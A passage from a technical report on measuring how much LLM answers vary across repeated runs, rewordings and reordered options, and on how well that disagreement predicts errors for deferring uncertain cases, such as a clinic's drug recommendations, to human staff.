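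The pairwise flip rate doesn't have this bias. For an 80/20 split it averages 0.32 at any number of runs, so it is a better choice when some cases have more runs than others.

### Separating random decoding from wording

If both the wording and the random decoding vary, one score mixes two causes. Suppose that one wording always produces metformin, and another produces metformin and linagliptin equally often. With equal use of both wordings, the overall split is 75/25 and the entropy is 0.56. The average entropy within a wording is 0.35, which is the part due to random decoding. The remaining 38% of the total is due to wording:

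total entropy = average entropy within a wording + part due to wording

The last term is the mutual information between wording and answer. It measures how much, on average, learning which wording the model received reduces uncertainty about its answer.

With few runs per wording, this calculation exaggerates the effect of wording, because small samples differ by chance. *Mapping from Meaning* splits variance in a similar way and gives a baseline for this exaggeration. With m runs per wording, about 1/m of the variation will appear to come from wording even if wording has no effect. For Llama 2-Chat on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 53.5% of the variation appeared to come from wording when there were six wordings with two runs each, against a baseline of 50%. With two wordings and six runs each, the share was only 38.0%, but this is much better evidence that wording mattered because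 the baseline was 16.7%.

Comparing pairs of runs avoids the problem. The software counts how often two runs of the same prompt disagree, then how often two runs of different versions disagree, and subtracts the first rate from the second. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), with seven wordings per question and five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, runs disagreed more often across wordings than within a single wording. Ok and colleagues made the same comparison for reordered answer options, using three recent OpenAI models on MMLU.

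| Model | Change | Same prompt twice | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Reworded | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Reordered | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Reordered | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Reordered | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The Qwen figures are for TruthfulQA and count a disagreement only when one answer is right and the other wrong, whereas the OpenAI figures count any change of option. For Sol and Terra, reordering did not clearly change answers more often than repeating the same question. The two methods may still change the answers to different questions, so even equal rates wouldn't make them interchangeable.

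GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2% of questions across four orders, compared with 16.8% after a single repeat. Most of the gap comes from comparing four runs with two, so it is not evidence that reordering doubled the instability.

Flouro and Chadwick instead turn random decoding off so that only the wording varies. Some noise remains, although they describe this as removing sampling noise entirely. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs without random decoding still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also points out that an ambiguous prompt can make random decoding more variable, so variation attributed to decoding may originate in the input.

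### The case for varying the wording

Two papers from 2024 made the early case for rewording, using models that newer ones have replaced. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that resampling tends to repeat a model's confident errors, whereas rewording can expose them. They asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so five resampled answers would all be "No" about 66% of the time. Of four paraphrases, two produced "Yes" and two "No", each with a likelihood of at least 83%. This disagreement lowered the confidence score to 0.50.

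Their score compares the answer under judgement, y_j, with the answers to the other versions:

confidence = Σ w_i s(y_j, y_i) / Σ w_i, summed over every i except j

Here s is the similarity between two answers, and the weight w_i is higher for paraphrases closer to the original question, which limits the effect of a bad paraphrase. Across GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, the method roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with reductions from 30% to 70%. The method could also raise the temperature, which Gao and colleagues found helped, so the changes in wording don't account for all of the reduction. The improvement levelled off at about five altered prompts, but this is an average over many questions and doesn't show that five matching answers are strong evidence about one patient.

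*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why rewording would work. Inside the model, a boundary separates questions that get answer A from those that get answer B. Let d be a question's distance from the boundary on A's side. A paraphrase moves the question by a random amount ε, and the answer stays A as long as d + ε is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution of the right width, the answer stays A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is also the probability that the model's last layer assigns to A. A question at d = 2 would keep its answer in 88% of paraphrases, and one at d = 0.2 in 55%.

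Under these assumptions, someone without access to the model's internal probabilities can estimate them by counting how often it gives each answer. But these probabilities reflect the model's own confidence, which may be misplaced. A question far on the wrong side of the boundary will get the same wrong answer under almost any paraphrase.

The paper measures its main gains against a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. Random decoding alone is a fairer baseline. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, rewording raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.600 with random decoding alone to as much as 0.864. For Llama-2-13B, the best rewording method reached only 0.743, compared with 0.753 for random decoding alone, so even in 2024 the benefit depended on the model.

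*Mapping from Meaning* provides a cleaner test because it holds the number of answers fixed. It argues that a model learns from particular strings of words, so the model's answers to one wording may reflect that wording more than the question's meaning. Averaging over paraphrases should come closer to the model's uncertainty about the question itself. The score in these tests is the total variance of the answers, after each is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

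For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, and one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.849. With twelve answers, one wording gave 0.835, six wordings with two answers each gave 0.864, and four wordings with three answers each gave 0.874. On Natural Questions, the gain with six answers was smaller, from 0.668 to 0.696, and plain entropy didn't improve.

The gain also depended on the model's training. With twelve answers, moving from one wording to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2-Chat on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836. For the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, it rose from 0.875 to 0.881. *Mapping from Meaning* suggests that chat training made the model depend more on wording. If so, varying the wording partly restores a signal that chat training had weakened.

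In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues showed that rewording still changes behaviour in somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. They compared one answer to each of five wordings with five answers to a single wording. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, using five wordings raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points. This helps a deferral rule, because a right answer among wrong ones creates a disagreement that might otherwise be missing. But the share of questions with five right answers fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points, so a rule that requires unanimity would also defer on some questions the model had answered correctly all five times with a single wording. They didn't measure which effect matters more for catching errors.

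The same counting works for other input changes. For example, the cross-context score C3 from *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) applies it to answers given under different added contexts.

### The noise floor

To tell whether a change to the input has an effect, a team needs to know how much difference chance alone would produce. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two groups of 20 runs on the identical prompt will differ in accuracy by 12.5 points on average. The average absolute difference will therefore be above zero even if the change does nothing.

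Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap to create the mock groups for correcting their irrelevant-text results. They formed each group by drawing at random, with repeats allowed, from the answers to the unchanged question. They repeated the draw many times, averaged the instability between the groups, and subtracted this noise floor from the measured instability.

The subtraction leaves an estimate of the added text's effect. Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting removes only the average noise and doesn't make the estimate unbiased.

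A permutation test does a similar job. It pools the answers from both versions of a prompt, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups, and checks how often those groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. Yang, Levy and colleagues used this test in *Compared to What?* (2026) on 100 medical cases, with ten answers to each version of a prompt. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the case in an uncertain or colourful style. In 14 of 24 tests, the edit had a larger effect than resampling.

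They then used a second baseline, a paraphrase that, where possible, changed about as many words as the edit did. Twelve of the 14 effects could no longer be distinguished from this baseline, though the second test was also stricter in other ways. In a separate experiment with medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%. A clinic that saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was biased by gender, when rewording a sentence had nearly the same effect.

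These tests need many cases or many runs. Suppose four runs of the original question all name metformin, but only two of four runs of a paraphrase do. If the paraphrase had no effect, the two other answers would both fall in the paraphrased group 21% of the time by chance. With four runs on each side, only a complete reversal would fall below the usual 5% threshold. So the clinic can't tell from this patient's eight runs whether the paraphrase caused the disagreement.

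The software can defer a case without determining whether paraphrasing or random decoding changed the answer. An answer that changes through random decoding is still unstable, so the software shouldn't subtract the noise floor (the variation across repeated runs of the same input) from a patient's score. The noise floor helps the team decide whether paraphrases are worth including.

### Which answer the score judges

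The software may release either the answer to the original question or the most common answer across all runs. Suppose the original run names linagliptin and the other seven name metformin. The agreement share is 0.875, which measures support for metformin. If the clinic has already shown the doctor linagliptin, the relevant figure is zero, since none of the other seven runs agreed with it.

The choice also affects the score in the Jay-Z example. Gao and colleagues judged the original answer, "No", and the answers to two of the four paraphrases matched it, which gives 0.50. "No" is also the majority among all five answers, with an agreement share of 0.60. Entropy and the pairwise flip rate are easier to misuse here because they describe the whole set of runs, so they stay the same whichever answer the system releases.

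The original answer and the majority answer differ in quality often enough to matter. For the median model in the October study by Faghih and colleagues, the original wording and the majority of wordings got different grades on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. If a team calculates the AUROC using errors in the majority answer but releases the original answer, it will have measured a different system from the one it runs.

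Testing a score against the majority answer can also make the score look better than it is. In the ARC-Challenge tests from *Just rephrase it!*, Mistral-7B answered 74.2% of the original questions correctly, and its internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.741. When the paraphrases added detail to the question, the agreement share had an AUROC of 0.847, but the majority answer was right only 60.2% of the time. Rewording had introduced errors, and some of the higher AUROC may have come from detecting them. On the Brier score, which combines accuracy with calibration and is better when lower, the two methods were nearly equal (0.503 for the internal probabilities and 0.509 for rewording).

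If paraphrases lower accuracy on the clinic's past cases, the software can keep the original answer and use the other runs only to check it, with the share of those runs that disagree as its score. If the majority answer is more accurate than the original, as it often is under resampling, the software should release the majority answer and score it the same way.

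## How well disagreement has tracked errors on general tests

On public tests with an answer key, answers that change between runs are usually wrong more often than answers that stay the same. The AUROC for detecting errors this way has ranged from about 0.5, no better than guessing, to above 0.95. Much of that variation comes from the kind of question and how researchers graded the answers, so a team can't assume that a figure from one test will hold for its own cases.

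### Any disagreement among five runs

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested about the simplest form of the signal in *When Models Hesitate*. They sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and used the entropy of those answers as the disagreement score. Their 130 prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 MMLU questions and 30 instructions with a format constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits. Four models answered every prompt, giving 520 cases.

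| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs agree | 381 | 40 | 421 |
| Some disagreement | 38 | 61 | 99 |
| Total | 419 | 101 | 520 |

If every unstable case had been deferred, the model would have answered 81% of cases, and its error rate on those would have been 9.5%, down from 19.4% on all cases. Staff would have reviewed about 1.6 cases for each error caught, compared with 2.7 in the invented clinic. The difference in accuracy between stable and unstable answers was larger than it was for Laya in Khan and L's tests.

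Even one run that disagreed was a strong sign of error. The published coverage and accuracy figures imply that when four runs agreed and one didn't, the majority answer was wrong in about 37 of 69 cases. Coverage and accuracy were the same at every entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5. Any model would show this, because five runs can't produce an entropy between 0 and 0.50, so the result doesn't support Arana and colleagues' conclusion that the threshold needs little tuning.

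The pooled table mixes an easy task with two harder ones. AUROC was 0.963 on the format constraints, 0.680 on GSM8K and 0.656 on MMLU. For the format constraints, a program recorded only whether each output passed, and the entropy measured disagreement among those pass/fail results. Five passes therefore mean the answer is right by definition, whereas five runs that all name linagliptin can all be wrong. A deployed system with such a checker also has little use for disagreement, because it can simply reject any output that fails the check.

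An AUROC of 0.963 is possible only if at least 28 of the 30 format errors showed some disagreement. That leaves at most 33 detected errors among the 71 on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the flag missed more than half of the errors on the tasks that resemble the clinic's.

The mix of tasks also complicates the comparison between models. AUROC was 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini and 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low figure to its high accuracy, which left few errors to rank and a wide interval (0.514 to 0.768). But GPT-4o also passed every format constraint, so all 14 of its errors were on the other tasks, where the signal was weak. Sonnet made 10 of its 19 errors on format constraints, so the signal may work equally well on both models despite the difference in AUROC.

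### Resampling, paraphrasing and added context compared

*Is This Your Final Answer?* compares several signals on the same models. Its own score, cross-contextual consistency (C3), measures how much a model's answers shift when an irrelevant sentence on the same topic is added before the question. For example, a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might begin with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences, and a filter removed near duplicates. The researchers collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence.

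C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

Here P is the distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution with added sentences, and D is a distance between them, scaled from 0 to 1. For short answers, D compares how often each answer occurs with and without the added sentences. A C3 near 1 means the added sentences made little difference.

C3 differs from agreement. If a model names metformin in 60% of runs both with and without the added sentence, the two distributions match and C3 should be near 1, although the agreement share is only 0.6. In practice, the two scores will be correlated, because two groups of answers differ more by chance when the model's answers are split. Some of C3's success may therefore come from the same random variation that resampling measures directly.

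The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over 16 models. "Stated confidence" is a number the model gives for how sure it is.

| Test | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Added context (C3) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
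| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
| MMLU High School Statistics (multiple choice) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on all six tests, but it beat resampling by only 0.015 to 0.079 and needed 60 answers per question. The estimates settled after about 20 answers per condition, so the clinic's eight runs would be too few to calculate C3 well.

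Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain resampling on every test. The researchers attribute this to faulty paraphrases, since a model that rewrites a question can swap two of its parts or change its intent. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing good and bad paraphrases. In *Mapping from Meaning*, six wordings beat six samples of one wording for GPT-3.5. Since the results conflict, a team has reason to start with resampling, which is easier to set up.

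Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the statistics questions, resampling scored 0.784 for Llama-3.1-405B and 0.739 for GPT-4.1, but below 0.55 for nine of the 16 models. For those nine, deferring the least consistent answers would have been little better than deferring at random.

The researchers also checked whether the added sentences gave away answers or misled the models. Across 26 models, the number of right answers to the statistics questions changed little on average, so the sentences probably didn't help or hurt the models overall. Gains on some questions could still have offset losses on others, as they did when Zhang and colleagues added random text.

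### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used many more samples and much harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 students sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, collecting 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option science questions, and from AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several students usually worked on the same question, each with their own prompts, so Ding could see which errors recurred.

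Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 0 means that agreement carries no information about correctness. Across 12 combinations of test, model and prompting method, the correlation ran from 0.20 to 0.59. To compare this with other studies, it can be converted roughly into an AUROC:

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / (2√(3p(1 − p)))

Here ρ is the correlation and p is the share of majority answers that are right. The formula ignores ties in the agreement share. It gives about 0.62 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where the correlation was weakest, and about 0.87 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, where it was strongest.

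The consequences for deferral are easier to see at a fixed threshold. Suppose a system releases an answer to a GPQA question only when at least 80% of the 50 runs agree:

| Model | Error rate without deferral | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

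For GPT-4.1, the rule would send 23% of the questions to staff and lower the error rate by only four points. GPT-4.1 was the largest of the three models and gave the most consistent answers, but it was no more accurate than mini on these questions. Telling mini to reason step by step made the same threshold considerably more useful, mainly because more of its answers were right to begin with.

The 48% figure has a 95% interval of 40% to 56%, which doesn't include the uncertainty added by the study's design. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key, and a model that consistently gives a defensible answer to such a question counts as confidently wrong. Unreadable answers also counted as wrong.

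Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt, and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than mini's (average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82), and each model was right on 48% of the questions. GPT-4.1 therefore does seem to be more consistent without being more accurate. The differences in calibration and correlation were in the same direction as before, but were too small to confirm with 48 questions.

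#### What happened when the options moved

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, and sampled each one 50 times in its original order and in two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

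Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A bias against D doesn't obviously explain this, because the right answers were spread evenly across the letters in the original order. The models may have seen the questions in that order during training, or the drop may be partly chance, since the intervals for mini overlap. The finding about content is more useful for deferral, and it supports rotating the options instead of only resampling.

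#### Claude models and errors in common

Ding also sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models ten times on 48 GPQA questions:

| Model | Correlation with correctness (95% interval) | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 36% |

Opus, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers, reaching the 80% threshold on 88% of the questions. Ding interprets this as a repeat of the GPT-4.1 pattern. The evidence is thin because Opus scored 58% to Sonnet's 63%, a difference of about two questions out of 48, and Ding couldn't control the temperature. The scores also look low. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 69% of the full GPQA Diamond set correctly when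 it reasoned first. Ding's prompts, choice of questions or reading of the answers may have made the Claude models look worse than they are, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models would perform in a clinic.

Models from different companies share some errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent. GPT-4.1 and Haiku both got the same 15 shared questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance given the options each tends to pick.

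Disagreement between models can still help identify errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, sampled Qwen2.5-7B 100 times on each of 500 MMLU questions, and the share of samples that agreed predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.653. Comparing the model's answer with one answer each from two larger models by other developers reached 0.774 with a small fraction of the compute. The choice of models mattered, because the average over all possible pairs was 0.671. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, disagreement between models best separated wrong answers from right ones when a model's own samples agreed, which is when resampling gives no warning.

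### Why the signal varies

#### Lucky guesses and the number of options

Multiple-choice questions limit what any disagreement score can achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi works out the limit for an idealised model that either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 for four options. The share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c). A perfect score could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could only toss a coin between a lucky guess and an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

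K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions for which it gave a readable answer. The formula implies that it knew 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of those it got right, which puts the limit at 0.735. Its agreement share reached 0.605. No score could have done much better on this model and test, so a lower figure than for arithmetic doesn't show that the signal failed. The limit is only a rough guide, because real models often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

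Answers to open questions can vary more than answers to multiple-choice questions. Two random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time, while two random whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost never do. Althoubi sampled eight open models eight times per question and found that disagreement tracked errors much better on questions with open answers. For the Qwen3 models, AUROC was 0.918 to 0.956 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open answers. Across all eight models, it was 0.723 to 0.868 on the ten-option MMLU-Pro and 0.605 to 0.800 on GPQA Diamond. The difference in format probably also explains why Ding's correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA.

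Guessing is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-32B with reasoning was right on 87.5% of its readable MMLU-Pro answers, which puts its limit at 0.992, but its agreement share reached only 0.771. Most of that gap comes from the model repeating the same wrong answers, which the next section covers.

#### Model accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether the signal strengthens or weakens as models improve. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, C3 generally tracked correctness better in the larger Llama and Mistral models. In Ding's study, the signal was weaker in the largest GPT-4.1 model than in mini. Althoubi compared a smaller and a larger model in each family. The larger one always had the higher AUROC on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro the result depended on the family. Ding's result is a good reason to test a new model before trusting its agreement, but it doesn't show that the signal is weaker in strong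 models generally.

A model's accuracy affects how useful a flag is, even when AUROC stays the same. At the invented clinic, 37.5% of flagged cases are wrong. If a better model were wrong in 1% of cases instead of 10%, and the flag caught the same shares of right and wrong answers, about 5% of flagged cases would be wrong. The AUROC would still be 0.74, but the flag would no longer be worth using if an error counted ten times as much as a referral.

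### Testing the signal on your own cases

The results above justify trying the signal, but they can't supply a threshold for a particular system. The team needs past cases from the same source as the live ones, with answers that someone has checked, and enough of them to contain a good number of errors. For a yes-or-no flag, the standard error of the AUROC is approximately

½ √[ s(1 − s)/W + t(1 − t)/R ]

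where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right answers, s is the share of wrong answers flagged and t is the share of right answers left unflagged. With the clinic's 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% interval around 0.74 is about 0.05 either way. With 10 errors in 100 cases, it is about 0.16 either way, so the flag might be excellent or barely useful.

The same arithmetic applies to results that developers publish about their own monitoring tools. Suppose a developer reports an AUROC of 0.70 for one classifier, from 500 items with 50 errors. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.78, and it doesn't account for the developer having chosen the model and test. Adding a second classifier that flips less often would show that flip rates vary, but not that flips predict errors. Unless the developer also compares the method with plain resampling and reports how many wrong answers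 never flipped, the results justify little more than a trial of the tool.

Once the team has its cases, it can run the test as follows:

1. Fix the model version, prompts, temperature and number of runs at the values the live system will use, and record them. Ali also recommends a separate random seed for each sampled answer, because a shared seed can make unrelated questions go right or wrong together.
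2. Grade whichever answer the live system will release, the original or the majority.
3. Count unreadable answers separately. One model in Althoubi's data seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until he removed replies that matched no option.
4. Fill in the two-by-two table of stable and unstable, right and wrong answers, for each type of task as well as overall. The pooled results from Arana and colleagues show how one easy task can flatter the rest.
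5. Calculate a bootstrap interval for the AUROC, drawing whole questions rather than single runs, because eight runs of one question are not eight independent cases.
6. Compare the score with simple alternatives at the same cost. In Althoubi's tests, the length of the model's output alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open mathematics problems.

Grading deserves as much care as the score. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a random share q of the grades is wrong, the measured AUROC becomes

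AUROC × (1 − 2q) + q

If 10% of answers are misgraded, and right and wrong answers are equally common, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74. At the clinic, where only 10% of answers are wrong, misgraded right answers would make up half of the apparent errors, and the measured AUROC would fall to about 0.65. A team that finds a weak signal should therefore have someone recheck the stable answers marked wrong before giving up on the signal.

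*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) finds that random grading errors preserve the expected ranking of methods, but errors that depend on the length of an answer can favour one method over another. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable grader for each method, semantic entropy ranked in the top three in 33% of comparisons, up from 12.5%. An exact check avoids this problem when the answer is a drug name or a number. For free text, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judge models and averaging the results.

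Reading some of the graded answers is also worthwhile. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, the figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only about 15% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly in the resampling runs, which is worse than guessing among five options, but about 70% in the runs that asked for its confidence. The low score is more likely due to a fault in the prompt or in how its answers were extracted than to a lack of knowledge. Such a fault would make a model look confidently wrong on many questions in a row.

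The last check is whether the fall in errors among released answers justifies the number of cases sent to staff.

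## Errors that stay the same in every run

A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every run. No disagreement score can distinguish stable errors from stable right answers, so stable errors limit what any threshold can achieve. A team can calculate this limit from its own past cases.

### The ceiling

The clinic's 840 stable cases all have a disagreement score of zero, so any threshold releases or defers all of them together, including the 40 errors. If σ is the share of errors that are stable, a disagreement score can catch at most 1 − σ of the errors without deferring every stable case. At the clinic, σ is 0.4, so the limit is 60%. Arana and colleagues' four models had a similar share, with 40 of their 101 errors stable across five runs.

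If the system also deferred all 840 stable cases, it would catch their 40 errors, at 21 referrals per error, but it would answer nothing. Deferring a random half of them would leave the error rate among the rest at about 4.8%. That rate, the number of stable errors divided by the number of stable cases, is normally the lowest selective risk the score can reach.

AUROC has a ceiling as well. Let t be the share of right answers that are stable, which is 800/900 at the clinic. An ideal graded score would rank every unstable error above every right answer. A stable error can only tie with the stable right answers, which counts as half, and it ranks below the unstable right ones. This gives

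highest AUROC = (1 − σ) + σt/2

or 0.78 for the clinic. The yes-or-no flag already reaches 0.74, so a finer score could add only about 0.03.

A finer score can't raise either ceiling, but a new kind of change can, if it makes some of the stable errors flip.

### How common stable errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took the model's answer with random decoding off, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a stable error only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

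One study compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while the number of stable errors was about the same or slightly higher.

If that trend holds, a better model can make the flag less useful. Suppose the clinic upgrades, and its unstable errors fall from 60 to 20 while its stable errors stay at 40. The total falls from 100 to 60, but the flag now catches about 33% of the errors instead of 60%. The trend comes from 2024 models that answered without long reasoning, and a temperature of 0.5 makes repeated answers more likely. The clinic should therefore measure σ again rather than assume it has risen.

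Tan and colleagues then tested several ways to detect errors. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a stable error and another in which every wrong answer varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both question sets.

| Method | Stable errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
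| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If stable errors all score zero and right answers score zero or more, the AUROC is t/2, where t is the share of right answers that score zero, so it can't exceed 0.5. It would be 0.44 at the clinic. A few values in the table are slightly above 0.5, probably because the entropy was computed from ten samples rather than from the 16 answers used to define the errors.

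The other rows are more informative because those methods don't rely on agreement and could have done well. All of them did worse on stable errors. The classifier held up best, even though Tan and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on the other. The model's internal activity therefore contains some information that its repeated answers don't. The classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers.

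### Reasoning makes wrong answers repeat

A larger model differs from a smaller one in many ways, so a trend with size can't show what makes errors stable. Althoubi made a cleaner comparison with Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions eight times per question, with reasoning on and with it off.

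To measure how often wrong answers repeat, he used a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong runs and n_a is the number that gave wrong answer a. Suppose six of eight runs are wrong, with four naming linagliptin, one atorvastatin and one amlodipine. Then C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.40. If all six named linagliptin, C would be 1. C is one minus the pairwise flip rate among the wrong answers.

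The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model. "Mostly wrong" is the share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were right. AMC is another American school mathematics competition.

| Test | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
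| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests), by a median of 0.13. Questions that the models mostly got wrong also became rarer in all ten, by a factor of 2.7 on average.

The model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and those that remain may simply be on harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. Many of the individual increases were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence comes from their consistency.

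Althoubi argues that a habit of picking certain letters can't explain the result, because the weights and the options were the same in both modes. Reasoning could still strengthen or weaken such a habit. But Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in models that reason at length, which would lower the index, and the index also rose on mathematics questions that had no options.

#### Why voting hardly suffers

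Li and Li's calculation showed that a right answer that appears in a minority of runs usually loses the vote when the wrong answers match. Reasoning makes the wrong answers match more often, but it also puts the right answer in the minority on fewer questions.

On MATH-500, these effects roughly cancelled. An eight-run vote raised accuracy by 1.1 points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and the vote removed about a quarter of the errors in each group. On the other four tests, the vote removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others, so repeated errors didn't make voting less useful there either.

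#### What this means for deferral

A deferral rule can catch an error that a majority vote would not. If five runs give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, the vote picks the wrong answer, but the agreement share is only 0.63, so most thresholds would send the case to a person. The rule fails when all or nearly all runs give the same wrong answer.

Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it on MATH-500, and 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without it on the other tests combined. The larger model showed the same pattern. These differences are uncertain because reasoning had the lower AUROC on only three of the five tests, and none of the individual differences could be distinguished from chance.

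A lower AUROC is also a poor reason to turn reasoning off. Suppose the clinic's model makes 100 errors without reasoning, 40 of them stable, and 50 errors with reasoning, 30 of them stable. The flag would catch 60% of the errors without reasoning and 40% with it, but the clinic would release only 30 wrong answers with reasoning, compared with 40 without. On GPQA Diamond, the larger Qwen3 model had almost the same AUROC in both modes (0.773 and 0.772), but its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% with reasoning. At equal coverage, the reasoning mode should therefore release fewer errors.

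### One attractive wrong answer

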